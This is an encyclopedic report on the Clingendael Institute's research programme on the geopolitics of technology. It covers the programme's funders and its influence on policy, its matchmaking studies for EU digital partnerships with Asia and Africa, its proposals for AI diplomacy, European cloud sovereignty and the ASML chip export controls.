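# The Clingendael Institute's research on the geopolitics of technology

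## The programme, its researchers and its funders

The Clingendael Institute (the Netherlands Institute of International Relations 'Clingendael') is a think tank and diplomatic academy in The Hague. Five smaller institutes in the same field merged to form it in 1983, according to its website. Its research arm writes reports and policy advice, and its academy trains diplomats, civil servants, military staff and aid workers. In 2025 the institute had more than 70 researchers and over 140 publications, and the academy ran about 250 courses for some 3,500 people, according to its annual report, *Towards a More Resilient Europe in an Uncertain World* (2026). The institute is a foundation and describes itself as independent of any political, commercial or religious movement. It is nonetheless close to the Dutch state. Jaap de Hoop Scheffer, a former foreign minister and NATO secretary general,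 chairs its supervisory board, and another former foreign minister and a retired general sit on it.

### What the programme works on

"Geopolitics of Technology and Digitalisation" is one of fifteen research programmes and centres in that annual report. Its page on the institute's website dates from 24 August 2022, but Clingendael researchers were already publishing papers on Europe's digital links with Asia in 2019. The programme has no department of its own and draws on the EU and Global Affairs unit and the Security Unit. The academy teaches the programme's findings in courses.

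Clingendael's *Geopolitics of technology and digitalisation* gives the programme three aims. The first is to help protect Dutch and European society from unwanted foreign influence, through work on cyber security, supply chains and critical materials. The second is to promote European principles and competitiveness abroad, which involves development policy and Global Gateway, the EU programme launched in December 2021 for infrastructure and digital investment in other countries. The third is to shape digital rules on matters such as data, online trade and digital identity.

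DigiD, the login that Dutch residents use to deal with government bodies online, is a good example of the kind of dependency that occupies these researchers. In May 2026 DutchNews (2026) reported that Solvinity, a Dutch cloud company whose services support DigiD and several government departments, was on the verge of passing into American ownership. Under the CLOUD Act, a US law, American authorities can demand data from American companies even when the data sits on servers abroad. So a routine visit to a Dutch government website could come to rest on a supplier that answers to a foreign government. The Dutch government will allow only a European company to operate DigiD, according to a headline in NL Times (2026). But DigiD is hardly an isolated case. The Dutch tax office is moving to Microsoft systems, and the public broadcaster NOS found that 67% of some 16,500 websites of government bodies,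 hospitals, schools and other essential organisations had a link to at least one American cloud service. (That figure counts a site with one minor American component the same as a site that runs entirely on American servers.)

The extent of this danger is disputed. The Dutch government's *Informatie- en communicatietechnologie (ICT)* (2024), a letter to parliament about cloud services, cited a study by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, which rated the chance of American authorities obtaining Europeans' data under the CLOUD Act as low. It also cited Amazon's own reports, which since 2020 had recorded no handover to the US government of data stored outside the United States. Users can encrypt files before uploading them, but they then lose functions such as search and shared editing. The government was more worried about lock-in, in which a customer that has built its systems around one supplier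 finds it hard to leave, whatever that supplier later does.

Digital sovereignty is the ability of a state or the EU to make its own choices about the digital technology it depends on. It comes in degrees. For cloud services, Clingendael's researchers have described a minimal version, in which contracts fall under European jurisdiction and comply with European law, and a stricter one, in which the data must also stay on EU territory. In the strictest version, the cloud is treated as a matter of national security, and the supplier's nationality also counts. If DigiD ran on American-owned servers in the Netherlands, it could comply with European law and keep all its data in the country but still fail the nationality requirement.

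Economic security is the wider idea of protecting an economy against coercion, supply disruption and the loss of sensitive technology. Dutch and European officials often group policies for it under "protect" (guarding against risks), "promote" (strengthening home industry) and "partner" (working with trusted countries). The cabinet used these English words in its letter on the cloud, putting rules that shield customers under "protect", support for new cloud providers under "promote", and exchanges with companies and other governments under "partner". These categories only partly overlap with the programme's own aims, since "promote" on the programme's page is mostly about what Europe does abroad.

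The technology stack is the set of layers that make up a digital system, from raw materials and chips through cloud services to applications. In the DigiD case, the phone app is the top layer, Solvinity's cloud lies beneath it, and the servers and their chips are below that. A country can be self-sufficient in one layer but dependent on other countries in another. This is why the programme's researchers rarely recommend that Europe make everything itself. Okano-Heijmans has argued instead for spending money where the EU already competes and could control a chokepoint. This approach aims for indispensability, which means controlling something others cannot do without and so gives them a reason not to apply pressure.

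### The researchers

The programme is led by Maaike Okano-Heijmans, who appears as Maaike Heijmans in recent publications, such as Heijmans and Gomes's 2026 brief on AI partnerships. According to Clingendael's *Maaike Heijmans*, she studied at Waseda University in Tokyo and worked at the Japanese embassy in The Hague before joining the institute in 2006, and received a doctorate from the University of Antwerp in 2012 for research on economic diplomacy, mainly Japan's. From 2016 to 2020 she was scientific coordinator of a research network that advised the European Commission and the EU's diplomatic service on the Asia-Pacific. That background partly explains why the early papers looked at digital links with Asia and only later ones at Europe's own dependence. AI is now a larger part of her work. She joined the advisory board of AI4POL, an EU-funded project running from 2025 to 2027 that studies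 the practical effects of European AI rules, according to Clingendael's *Head of Tech Maaike Heijmans participates in European research project on AI* (2024).

Brigitte Dekker co-wrote the early papers on digital connectivity, meaning the telecommunications infrastructure, digital business and regulation that link countries. Dekker is now a research associate, Clingendael's term for an expert who has a contract but is not an employee. Dekker is also writing a doctoral thesis at Radboud University in Nijmegen on governance in the digital age.

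Alexandre Gomes, a research fellow, has technical training that the others lack. He took a master's degree in electrical and computer engineering in Lisbon and worked as an IT consultant in Europe, Mexico, Saudi Arabia and Iran before taking a second master's, in political science, at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam in 2022. Clingendael's page *Alexandre Ferreira Gomes* lists AI, quantum technology, cloud sovereignty and export controls among his subjects. He wrote the institute's 2024 policy brief on the cloud with Okano-Heijmans and is the first author of *From Plausible Tomorrows to Prompt Action on AI* (Gomes, Aartsma and colleagues, 2025), a study of AI and Dutch national security. His co-authors on the study include Jelle van den Wijngaard, who was also a research fellow in the programme when it appeared in November 2025, and Koen Aartsma, who runs the institute's foresight work from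 the Security Unit. Aartsma's involvement is an example of the programme drawing on staff from other parts of the institute.

### Money and independence

Clingendael had a turnover of about 21.2 million euros in 2025, up from 12.7 million in 2021. It employed 116 people and carried out more than 600 projects, averaging at most about 35,000 euros each. It lost 286,000 euros, which the annual report attributes to the costs of recruiting a new general director and a new head of the academy, hiring around ten programme leads, a legal case involving a supplier, and the transition after the foreign ministry reduced its activity grant. Reserves from earlier years comfortably cover the loss. These figures are for the whole institute, and Clingendael gives no separate figure for the technology programme, so outsiders cannot tell what it costs or which client pays most of it.

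Most of the institute's income comes from commissions. Ministries, companies and international organisations pay Clingendael for studies, scenarios or training courses that address their questions. Clingendael's *Income 2024* (2025) groups clients by how much they paid. Only the Dutch foreign and defence ministries paid more than 500,000 euros. The ministries of the interior and of economic affairs each paid between 150,000 and 500,000, and the European Commission between 10,000 and 50,000. The top band has no upper limit, so the two largest clients' share of the total is unknown. The list includes none of the big American cloud companies, which matters because the programme writes so much about them.

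Some of this money is less restrictive than a typical commission. Under PROGRESS, a multi-year framework, the foreign and defence ministries jointly fund research on foreign and security policy. The institute says such frameworks give its core research stability and independence. Okano-Heijmans leads the PROGRESS projects on geopolitics and great powers. Other studies respond to narrower requests. The General Intelligence and Security Service (AIVD), the Dutch domestic intelligence agency, paid for the 2024 brief on the cloud and, together with the Dutch Authority for Digital Infrastructure, commissioned the 2025 study of AI.

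The bodies that Clingendael advises are often the ones paying for the advice, which can influence the research even if nobody dictates a conclusion. The client usually picks the subject, and researchers who hope for another commission have a reason to soften their criticism. An intelligence service that pays for a study of AI will tend to get one about threats, which may support the case for its own work.

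Clingendael responds to concerns about client influence partly by leaving responsibility for reports with their authors. Gomes and colleagues name both clients at the front of their report and add that responsibility for its content "rests solely with the authors". The institute also refuses commissions for advocacy or lobbying, publishes its client list every year, discourages requests for anonymity and leaves the final decision on each assignment to its executive board. Transparify, which rates think tanks on funding transparency, has given it five stars out of five.

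These safeguards do more for transparency than for independence. It helps readers to know that the AIVD paid for a report, because they can take that into account. But a disclaimer only establishes who is responsible for the text. It doesn't show who framed the question, what the client said about the drafts, or which studies were never done because nobody would pay for them. The cut in the foreign ministry's grant could strengthen or weaken the institute's independence. It makes the institute less dependent on one ministry, and Clingendael says its wider range of clients helps protect it against the cuts. But it may also mean that more of the research has to start with a client willing to pay for it.

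When the interior minister sent the cloud brief to parliament, he called it independent research and named the AIVD as the client in the same sentence (de Jonge, 2024, *Informatie- en communicatietechnologie (ICT)*). The brief departed from government policy in at least one respect by suggesting that public procurement be used to encourage European cloud providers, whereas the cabinet's purchasing rules are neutral between countries. This is some evidence that the researchers do not simply repeat the government's views, but weaker evidence of their independence from the AIVD, since a security service is unlikely to object to a proposal for less reliance on foreign suppliers.

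### Access to policymakers

The programme's researchers reach the people they advise partly through "Track 1.5" dialogues, which are closed meetings between officials and outside experts. In 2025 they joined such meetings with partners from the United States, Japan, South Korea, India and four European countries. That year Okano-Heijmans also joined a roundtable on cloud sovereignty with King Willem-Alexander, and in May she spoke about the European cloud at the Politico AI and Tech Summit, of which Clingendael was an official partner. The researchers also reach people through the press. In June 2026 Okano-Heijmans commented in *Het Financieele Dagblad*, a Dutch business newspaper, after the US government intervened at the AI company Anthropic. The headline was advice to readers to make sure they could always switch to another AI model.

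In its annual report, Clingendael says the programme "played an active role in shaping" Dutch and European debates and policy agendas. It supports this with a list of publications, meetings and appearances. An invitation suggests that an organiser thought the expert worth hearing, but it is not evidence that any policy changed. Access also depends on things the researchers cannot control. The institute noted that after the Dutch cabinet fell in July 2025, it received fewer invitations to brief the House of Representatives and found it harder to get ministries to read its reports.

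The political response to the 2024 cloud brief is better documented than most. The brief came out on 1 March, and within two weeks parliament's digital affairs committee had asked the cabinet to respond formally. On 18 April Okano-Heijmans presented the same committee with a Clingendael position paper, *The Netherlands and the EU* (2024). One of its proposals was that European firms combine their services into a single package that could compete with the American ones, called a "Bijenkorf cloud" after the Dutch department store. A week later, during a committee debate, the government promised to look into the idea.

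This is about the clearest evidence of influence on record, but the credit is uncertain because the Dutch government's response of 20 September also cited a 2024 Berthub.eu article with the same department store in its title. The cabinet responded politely to the brief but mostly kept its position. It found the three levels of cloud sovereignty clear and promised to develop them further, but said that much of the analysis matched earlier studies and listed eleven measures that were already part of its policy. It kept its country-neutral procurement rules, with exceptions for national security, but agreed to examine whether dependence could count as a factor in buying cloud services. A later government letter on cloud policy built on this response. The brief had clearly become part of the official discussion, but it is much harder to say whether Dutch policy would have been different without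 it, because the cabinet was already working on the problem and had plenty of other advice.

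## Country studies: digital links with Asia and AI partnerships

The programme's earliest papers were about Europe's digital links with Asia, where Chinese companies were laying cables, building mobile networks and buying into local internet businesses. In October 2018 the EU adopted a strategy for connecting Europe and Asia, but it was mostly about transport and had only one short paragraph on digital matters. In *How to strengthen Europe's agenda on digital connectivity*, Okano-Heijmans (2019) argued that the EU was good at writing digital rules but had no strategy for the rest of digital connectivity.

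She asked a strategic question about each part of the field: whether networks were secure for infrastructure, who led in innovation and AI for business, and who set the standards for regulation. The EU was strong only on regulation, and mainly within its own borders. Its programme for digital development abroad was short of money and staff. The Asia–Europe Meeting, a forum for governments from both continents, held 112 events between 2013 and 2018, of which eight dealt with information technology and only one with digital connectivity. Meanwhile, China's Digital Silk Road, the digital arm of its Belt and Road infrastructure programme, combined networks with online shopping and payments. Chinese technology giants had invested in every Southeast Asian "unicorn" (a private start-up worth over a billion dollars).

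This argument drew on a contrast between three ways of governing data, which Dekker and Okano-Heijmans developed in their 2020 report *Europe's Digital Decade?* The EU's model puts privacy first, the American one business and the Chinese one state security. Under the European model, a taxi app's trip records are personal information that the state makes the company protect. Under the American model they are mainly a commercial asset, and under the Chinese one they are also something the state can use for surveillance. These models are simplifications. The EU, for instance, also wants data to move, and in 2019 it backed a Japanese proposal for international rules that would let data cross borders safely.

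European rules spread even without a strategy. Okano-Heijmans noted that Southeast Asian countries and Nigeria wanted to learn from the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and Indonesia later modelled its 2022 law on it. But Indonesia also buys 5G equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, so copying Europe's rules has not led it to choose European suppliers. This supports her view that Europe also needed companies and finance in these countries.

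Europe had begun to do more by 2020, when Clingendael's *The case for digital ODA*, a brief on digital development aid, pointed to a new EU digital strategy, a connectivity partnership with Japan and plans for Africa. In a chapter of *China's Digital Power* (2022), Dekker and Okano-Heijmans urged the EU to add market power and influence over technical standards to its regulatory power, and to give priority to Africa and the Indo-Pacific.

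*Towards an EU–ASEAN digital partnership* (2022), by Chan, Dekker and Okano-Heijmans, proposed that the EU and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) cooperate on digital infrastructure, rules for data and digital trade, and the digital economy, including financial technology. The report, partly funded by the EU, recommended that talks between the two blocs run alongside closer ties with individual countries. *Europe's & Taiwan's paths after world's first digital pandemic* (2021) found that Europe and Taiwan had similar strategic interests but different priorities and strengths. They could learn from each other's skills, but their shared worry about China did not lead to a common programme.

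### Matching Dutch strengths to foreign needs

The researchers applied these ideas to Global Gateway, an EU programme that mostly backs large infrastructure. Between October 2023 and April 2025 they published five briefs on what the Netherlands could contribute to it. Few member states can build such infrastructure alone, but the researchers argued that smaller countries could supply the applications that run on it, such as software for farms or hospitals. Their method, which they called "matchmaking", involves listing Dutch strengths, choosing partner countries, assessing those countries' needs, mapping what rivals offer, and then pairing strengths with needs.

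In *Dutch niches for Global Gateway in the digital domain*, Gomes and Okano-Heijmans (2023) named agricultural technology, financial technology, cybersecurity and data centres as Dutch strengths. They based the choice on interviews with experts and each sector's perceived importance to the economy, and acknowledged that nobody had a proper overview of how Dutch companies compared with foreign ones. Data centres are an odd choice, because the big cloud and data centre companies they name in the Netherlands are all American, although a Dutch company, PAIX, builds data centres in Africa. *Connecting the Dots* (Gomes and Okano-Heijmans, 2025) added health technology, educational technology, semiconductors and digital logistics.

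In line with Dutch policy, the studies covered countries with which the government wanted to combine trade and aid, first Kenya, Vietnam and Egypt, then Indonesia, South Africa and India. To assess these countries' needs, the researchers read national plans and consulted local experts. In *Digital Global Gateway*, Gomes, Kono and Okano-Heijmans (2023) thanked four experts for the first three countries, including two employees of the German development agency GIZ in Vietnam, and admitted that the right people had been hard to find. The later study named one expert per country.

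Documents and interviews of this kind can show what a government says it wants, and a good local expert can point out where the plans are unrealistic, but neither method shows what a hospital or a farmer would pay for. National plans also tend to cover nearly everything. Vietnam's includes health, education, finance, farming, forestry, fishing, customs, energy and manufacturing, so almost any exporter could find a match in it.

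*Harnessing the potential of Digital Global Gateway* (Gomes and Okano-Heijmans, 2025), for example, reported that almost 80% of Indonesians were online by early 2024, up from 64% in 2018. 4G reached about 85% of subdistricts, but 5G reached only about 1% of the population. The government wanted information and communication technology to grow from 4.4% of the economy to 21% by 2045. Fintech was doing well, while digital services in health, farming and education lagged. Security was also weak. In June 2024 a ransomware attack, in which hackers lock up data and demand payment, hit the country's temporary national data centres, and a senior official resigned.

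Europe's Chinese and American rivals were already active in Indonesia. Huawei's agreement with the mobile operator Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison included discounts of more than 20% compared with European competitors, and China offered digital training for 100,000 officials. The American company Starlink was selling satellite internet, and the American chip company Nvidia had announced an AI centre.

Indonesia's needs matched the Dutch list in cybersecurity, agritech, health technology and educational technology. Semiconductors also matched, but European chip companies were reluctant to invest because Indonesia lacked the infrastructure and skills. Since Europe could not compete on the price of networks, Gomes and Okano-Heijmans suggested entering the Indonesian market through health and educational technology.

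This is sensible advice, but it doesn't solve the price problem. The same researchers had described price as a key factor in Indonesia's software and hardware purchases in their earlier brief, and the government had announced cuts of about 18 billion dollars for 2025. Neither brief compares the price of a Dutch health or education product with that of a competitor. The list of needs has some outside support. In GovInsider's *Indonesia's digital economy strategy to close gap for AI infrastructure*, an Indonesian economic planner names agriculture, healthcare and financial services as promising sectors. But the planner also lists data centres, satellites and submarine cables among the government's priorities, which suggests that Indonesia still wants the big infrastructure that the researchers hoped to look beyond.

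South Africa is the hard case for Europe. Gomes and Okano-Heijmans described it as totally open to digital cooperation with China, with no concerns about China's approach. China overtook the EU as South Africa's largest trading partner in 2023. According to the brief, Chinese companies supply over 70% of the country's telecommunications infrastructure, although this figure comes from *Global Times*, a Chinese state-run newspaper. Two months later the researchers wrote of a "clear preference" for Chinese offers, which is a stronger claim than their evidence supports, because a country can be open to China and equally open to Europe. Even so, a European company cannot expect to win a contract there by warning about Chinese equipment, and would have to offer a better product or price. The researchers recommended setting up concrete projects with visible local benefits and publicising the results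 of EU cooperation with India and Brazil.

India looks like an easier partner, since it banned hundreds of Chinese apps after a border clash in 2020 and now keeps Chinese suppliers out of its telecom networks. But it is also a competitor that promotes its own digital identity and payment systems to other developing countries. In *Digital Global Gateway matchmaking*, Gomes and Okano-Heijmans (2023) expected European companies to have difficulty competing with these systems because they may suit local conditions better. They suggested that EU countries work with India in third countries and coordinate with Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. In 2025 Clingendael also argued for cooperation between Japan, India and the EU.

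The researchers sometimes start from what the Netherlands wants to sell. In February 2025 they wrote that partners' greatest needs should come before Europe's best offers. In April they recommended talks on logistics with Indonesia, South Africa and India, while acknowledging that none of the three had identified it as a special interest. There may be good reasons to discuss ports with major trading partners, but this recommendation does not follow from the partners' stated interests.

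Scale is another weakness. In 2022 the Dutch foreign ministry counted 69 digital projects abroad, of which 33 concerned social matters such as digital rights and only six concerned infrastructure. Almost no banks were involved, so Gomes and Okano-Heijmans, who did not know the budgets, inferred that most projects were small. Philips, the Dutch health technology company, sat on Global Gateway's business advisory group but by early 2025 was not involved in any announced project. Many officials in partner countries barely knew what Global Gateway was, partly because European embassies rarely used the name.

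The researchers' remedies included an EU export credit agency to help finance or insure sales abroad. Other researchers have found similar problems. ECDPM, a think tank on Europe's relations with Africa, concluded in *Financing inclusive digital transformation under the EU Global Gateway* that the EU had struggled to raise sizeable digital investments. In *From Team Nationals to Team Europe for digital connectivity*, Teevan, Muscat and Karaki (2026) found that member states still had trouble aligning their offers with each other and with EU policy. A Dutch agritech project could meet its own goals and still do little to change which networks or cloud services a country chooses.

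### From digital links to AI partnerships

Heijmans, Högklint and Gomes (2026) applied the same method to AI in *AI Diplomacy for a Multipolar World*, a brief for the Dutch foreign ministry. They proposed "trusted AI partnerships", which would offer other countries an alternative to American and Chinese systems and bring European companies new customers. One of their concerns is that AI models reflect the politics of the countries that make them. Chinese rules require generated content to reflect "socialist core values", and a US executive order from 2025 aims to keep what it calls "woke" AI out of the federal government. The two are not equivalent, because the American order covers only the government's own use of AI, but the order does complicate the older view that the United States cared mainly about business.

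A partnership could combine six components, depending on what the partner needs:

| Component | What Europe would offer | Dutch examples |
|---|---|---|
| Talent and capacity building | Training, research exchanges and visas | AI research units in Delft and Amsterdam; Clingendael's academy |
| Governance, regulation and auditing | Help with rules and with checking AI systems | A human rights assessment for algorithms; a public register of government algorithms |
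| AI for particular sectors | Tools adapted to local industries and services | Agritech, cybersecurity, health and educational technology |
| AI infrastructure | Investment in computing power, data centres, chips and energy | Data centres, networks and cables |
| Critical resources | Investment in raw materials and more modern mining | Technology transfer and investment |
| Human-centred approach | Transparency, user control and freedom to change supplier | A government policy of making software open source unless there is a reason not to |

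Some of these offers are further along than others, and Heijmans and colleagues concede that the Netherlands has been slow to carry out its open-source policy. Clingendael has a financial interest in the first component, since its academy sells the kind of training the brief recommends.

The six steps towards a partnership are the five matchmaking steps plus regular updating. For AI, the brief makes a first attempt at identifying Dutch niches, choosing partners, assessing their needs and matching the niches to those needs. It does not map rival AI offers in the same way, which is a serious gap because rival offers were the main difficulty in Indonesia and South Africa. The earlier work on Huawei's discounts is of limited help because a ministry choosing an AI model will also consider American companies. According to the brief, the United States and China dominate the most advanced models.

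The brief's most striking finding is that agritech and cybersecurity were in "unanimous demand" across all six countries. This finding comes from the digital briefs of 2023 and 2025, which studied digital needs in general. It shows that governments and local experts considered farming technology and security important, but not that they wanted AI for these purposes, let alone Dutch AI. A Kenyan farmer who needs market prices in a local language, for example, might be well served by a text-message service. Some agritech does use AI, such as to analyse satellite images of crops, so the earlier findings are a reasonable guide to where to ask about AI next.

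The Dutch side of the match is also uncertain. Heijmans and colleagues acknowledge that not all the Dutch sectors on their list have adopted AI widely, but they expect leading companies in these sectors to adopt it early and then export it. This forecast is plausible, but better evidence of demand would be a tender, a pilot project with a paying customer, or a ministry that chose a Dutch system over an American or Chinese one.

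### Four AI strategies and the Dutch one

In April 2026 the same three researchers compared the AI strategies of the United Kingdom, Denmark, France and Singapore in *Inspiration for AI Diplomacy*, again for the Dutch foreign ministry (Heijmans, Högklint and Gomes, 2026). They chose countries with strong AI policies or a lead in a field such as safety. They studied official documents, met experts and national representatives, and scored each country on four things: safety research, responsible use and data sovereignty, attracting investment, and building international consensus.

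The United Kingdom was strong on investment and research. Its AI Security Institute studies emerging risks and has built a platform for testing models. But the country had little AI-specific regulation and in 2025 refused to sign an international declaration on AI in Paris. Denmark concentrated on the public sector, where it hopes AI will save at least 50 million working hours a year by 2035. It also paid for language models that reflect Danish language and values. France set aside almost 2.5 billion euros for its strategy, supported a wide range of research and companies, and spread responsibility across existing ministries and agencies.

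The researchers found Singapore the most impressive model for the Netherlands because it is also small and has to choose where to focus. It concentrates on manufacturing, finance, transport and logistics, and biomedical science, and it has developed open tools for testing AI systems. The researchers likewise advised the Netherlands to invest in niches where its companies hold valuable data, and to focus research on preventing risks from large models. They warned against spending heavily on AI just because others were doing so.

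The comparison is more useful as a source of ideas than as evidence of what works. The researchers said most of the policies were too new to evaluate, and they published no scoring rules that would let readers check the diagrams. Much of the material is about domestic policy, although the report was meant to inform AI diplomacy. Denmark's AI strategy, for instance, discusses the rest of the world only briefly near the end. Denmark offers one useful diplomatic precedent, however. It was the first country to send an ambassador to Silicon Valley, but it later reduced its presence there to make room for an EU office.

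Dutch politicians had been asking for something similar. In 2024 parliament called for an international strategy on disruptive autonomous systems, and in November 2025 David van Weel, then foreign minister, wanted AI to become a regular part of trade missions. When the comparison came out on 2 April 2026, Clingendael described the government's international AI strategy as forthcoming, so both papers advised on a policy still being prepared. The clearest signs of their influence would be specific choices in the strategy, such as the six components or the proposed pairing of sectors and countries. Support for ethical AI would be much weaker evidence, because the government had already co-hosted a summit on responsible military AI in 2023 and published its own vision of responsible generative AI in 2024.

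## Dependency maps and a company survey: digital sovereignty and economic security

The country studies looked for places where Dutch and European companies could sell digital technology. The programme has also studied how much Europe relies on foreign technology and what a foreign government could do with that reliance. *Strengthening digital economic security in Europe* (Okano-Heijmans, Gomes and Kono, 2023) divides the technology stack into five layers and compares what six governments were doing about each. The Dutch economics ministry commissioned the study while the government was preparing its plans for digital autonomy.

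### A map of the technology stack

Software engineers use the word "stack" for the parts that make up one product. The researchers applied it to whole countries and kept the layers they considered most important for a government's freedom of choice. Germany was their first case study:

| Layer | What it contains | A German policy in this layer |
|---|---|---|
| Applications and services | The programs and services people actually use | AI strategy |
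| Data | Personal, business and other data | Data protection law |
| Soft infrastructure | Operating systems, databases and similar software, which cloud companies increasingly provide | Screening of foreign investment in IT security |
| Hard infrastructure | Chips, batteries, storage, sensors, cables and antennas | Quantum technology plan |
| Raw materials | The natural and man-made materials in all of this equipment | Raw materials strategy |

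In every layer the researchers separated policies that "promote and shape", such as funding for start-ups, from those that "regulate and protect", such as checks on foreign takeovers. The other five countries were France, Finland, the United States, China and India. International rankings helped the researchers choose them, but proved unreliable. China came 17th in one digital ranking and 55th in another, partly because the rankings gave weight to individuals' skills and internet access. In a tracker of scientific papers, however, China came first in all but one of the digital technologies the researchers looked at.

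The resulting map shows government policies, and Europe's dependence only indirectly. It shows that Germany has a strategy for raw materials, but not how long German factories could run if China stopped supplying those materials. Broad plans also take up more of the map than narrow ones. Industry 4.0, the German programme for digitising factories, appears in four of the five layers, even though most medium-sized German companies had not adopted advanced digital technology. The map is more useful as a sorted list of policies that the Dutch could borrow. The researchers recommended back-up plans for every layer, including analogue ones in case a foreign-run system fails.

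### Cloud services

Europe's dependence is easy to measure in cloud computing, which belongs mostly to the soft infrastructure layer. In the position paper that restated its 2024 brief *Too late to act?*, Clingendael put the American share of the European cloud market at 70 to 80%. European providers' combined share has since fallen to around 13%, according to Open Future's *Cloud infrastructure as a foundation for digital sovereignty* (2026).

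The researchers gave several explanations for this. American companies sell storage, databases, security and development tools together at attractive prices, while European providers are smaller and offer less complete packages. European start-ups also find it harder to raise venture capital. The American government is also a big customer. In 2022 the Pentagon awarded a contract worth 9 billion dollars to Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle.

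So the researchers wanted European governments to use their buying power. Governments would first decide which data, such as court files, medical records and the trade secrets of advanced technology companies, has to stay with European suppliers. Pilot projects would then start with less sensitive data and expand as the European services improved. This is a cautious way to build an industry, but the data most in need of protection would move last.

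American companies have begun to offer "sovereign clouds" for European customers. Clingendael's *From Common Worries to Digital Commons* (2026) dismisses these as "digital sovereignty washing", because the US government could still press the supplier to hand over data or interrupt the service. The report describes three alternatives. "Maximum sovereignty" means running open-source software, whose code anyone may use and change, on an organisation's own premises. "Sovereignty with an exit option" means paying a European company to manage open-source software, or using a provider partly under government control. "Sovereignty for now" means buying closed software from a European company.

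Solvinity, whose cloud supports DigiD, shows why the last option may only be temporary. A European supplier can be sold, and the Dutch government had to block Solvinity's American takeover in late May 2026, as Gore-Langton (2026) reported in *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*. With open-source software, a customer could in principle take the same system to another supplier, so a change of owner would matter less. The 2024 brief put more weight on the supplier's nationality, while the newer report emphasises being able to leave, which also addresses the government's worry about lock-in. But an organisation that runs its own servers needs people to maintain them, and a group of universities can arrange that more easily than a small municipality.

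### ASML and the limits of indispensability

Clingendael's *Beyond LEGO* (2025), a paper for IE University in Madrid, argues that Europe can't build its own version of everything in the technology stack. It makes the case by breaking an AI chatbot down into its parts, from raw materials and chips to data and algorithms. The paper proposes that Europe make itself indispensable by funding its strengths at chokepoints, the steps in production that others cannot get around.

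The reasoning is about deterrence. A foreign government is less likely to threaten to cut off Europe's cloud services if its own industry needs a machine that only a European company makes, because it has to expect Europe to withhold that machine in return. This works only if that government cannot find a replacement quickly and believes that Europe would retaliate.

AI chips are the programme's main example. Clingendael's *How AI Chips Became a Tool of Global Power* (2025) identifies three chokepoints in their production. The American company Nvidia designs most of them, with an estimated market share of up to 84%. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures more than 90% of the most advanced chips. The third is ASML, a Dutch company whose lithography machines use light to print tiny circuit patterns onto chips. Only ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines needed for the most advanced chips.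 The Japanese companies Canon and Nikon compete with it only in the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) technology.

Other think tanks have reached similar conclusions. Bruegel's *Revamping Europe's chips strategy* argues that the EU's planned second Chips Act should build on European strengths rather than try to copy whole chip ecosystems. The Centre for Future Generations' *Securing chip access through strategic indispensability* adds that Europe cannot win a subsidy race against the United States and China.

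The EU may struggle to create another ASML. MCC Brussels, a conservative think tank, points out that no EU digital sovereignty programme created the company. *Securing Europe's Digital Future* (2025), a brief by IE University's Center for the Governance of Change that is based on *Beyond LEGO*, recommends that the EU replicate the ASML model through public investment, but names no other European company in a comparable position. It also recommends support for European cloud providers. The case for that support is that Europe needs something to fall back on. Indispensability is a poor argument for it, because hardly anyone outside Europe depends on a European cloud.

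ASML's exports are also a good test of whether being indispensable protects a country from pressure. The company has been unable to sell its most advanced machines to China since 2019. The United States imposed broad controls on chip exports in October 2022, and the Netherlands and Japan followed with their own in 2023. American lawmakers now want to go further with the MATCH Act, which would push allies to match American controls on chipmaking equipment or face US restrictions. It would also stop ASML from servicing machines it has already sold to Chinese customers, according to *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (Quell, 2026). China accounts for about a fifth of ASML's expected sales this year.

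The Dutch tried to win over Congress partly by showing they were a reliable partner. On 23 June 2026 the foreign trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, signed the country up to Pax Silica, an American-led alliance that coordinates chip and AI supply chains to reduce reliance on China. The Netherlands had attended its launch in December 2025 but waited to join alongside other Europeans. The EU also joined (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). According to *The Netherlands joins Pax Silica alliance* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026), membership would strengthen economic security and help the country keep its leading role in chips.

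Membership did not stop the bill's supporters, who in November were planning to attach it to the annual US defence bill. Sjoerdsma told the Dutch parliament that month that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to". In early December parliament warned American lawmakers in a letter that the restrictions could undermine the technological lead they were meant to protect, as The Hague Insider reported in *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026). Prime Minister Rob Jetten was looking for European support.

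ASML's importance has therefore not deterred American pressure. It partly explains the pressure, because Washington has much to gain from controlling the exports of a company that China cannot easily replace. The Netherlands could in theory threaten to withhold EUV machines from the factories that make America's AI chips, but this would hurt ASML's best customers and damage an alliance the Dutch rely on for their defence. Nobody expects the Dutch to carry out such a threat, so it would deter little. The dispute is also mostly about ASML's less advanced machines, where it has competitors and a weaker position. However, the bill has not passed, and Washington might have listened to the Dutch even less without ASML.

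ASML did not prevent pressure from China either. In 2025 China blocked exports of chips made by Nexperia, a company based in the Netherlands, even though China's own chipmakers need ASML to maintain their machines. Carmakers around the world ran short of chips within weeks. The episode also suggests that a technology need not be especially advanced to be a chokepoint.

In 2023 Okano-Heijmans and colleagues at Clingendael advised the Netherlands not to act alone on export controls for chip equipment, which is close to what Jetten is now trying to do. Two years later Clingendael wrote that European companies faced a choice between following Washington, which would lose them Chinese customers, and loosening the controls, which would expose them to political risk. It did not say how closely the EU should align with the United States or China. For quantum technology, Okano-Heijmans and Gomes held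 interviews and two scenario workshops with export control experts. They recommended that Europe share information and assess risks together with Japan, South Korea, Singapore and India.

### What Dutch companies say about economic security

Governments can restrict exports and block takeovers, but companies decide where to buy most of their parts and software. *How Dutch companies deal with economic security* (Okano-Heijmans, van der Laan and Houtkamp, 2025) reports a survey of firms that work on critical technologies or provide vital services such as drinking water. The economics ministry commissioned the survey, and four business and technology organisations helped with it. Between 16 May and 8 July 2025, 90 companies started the questionnaire and 67 finished it. The researchers kept answers from unfinished questionnaires, so the number of responses varies by question.

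The researchers gave no overall response rate. No complete list of Dutch companies of this kind exists, and the researchers acknowledged that they could not tell whether the sample was representative. One organisation, Quantum Delta NL, had about 30 companies in its network, of which seven responded. Firms with links to such organisations probably hear more about economic security than others do, so the survey may overstate how familiar Dutch companies are with the subject.

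Of the 80 companies that answered, 54% said they were familiar or very familiar with the term economic security, 27% chose "neutral" and only 19% said they were unfamiliar or very unfamiliar. The best-known finding, that nearly half of the companies were "largely unfamiliar" with the term, depends on counting the neutral answers as unfamiliar.

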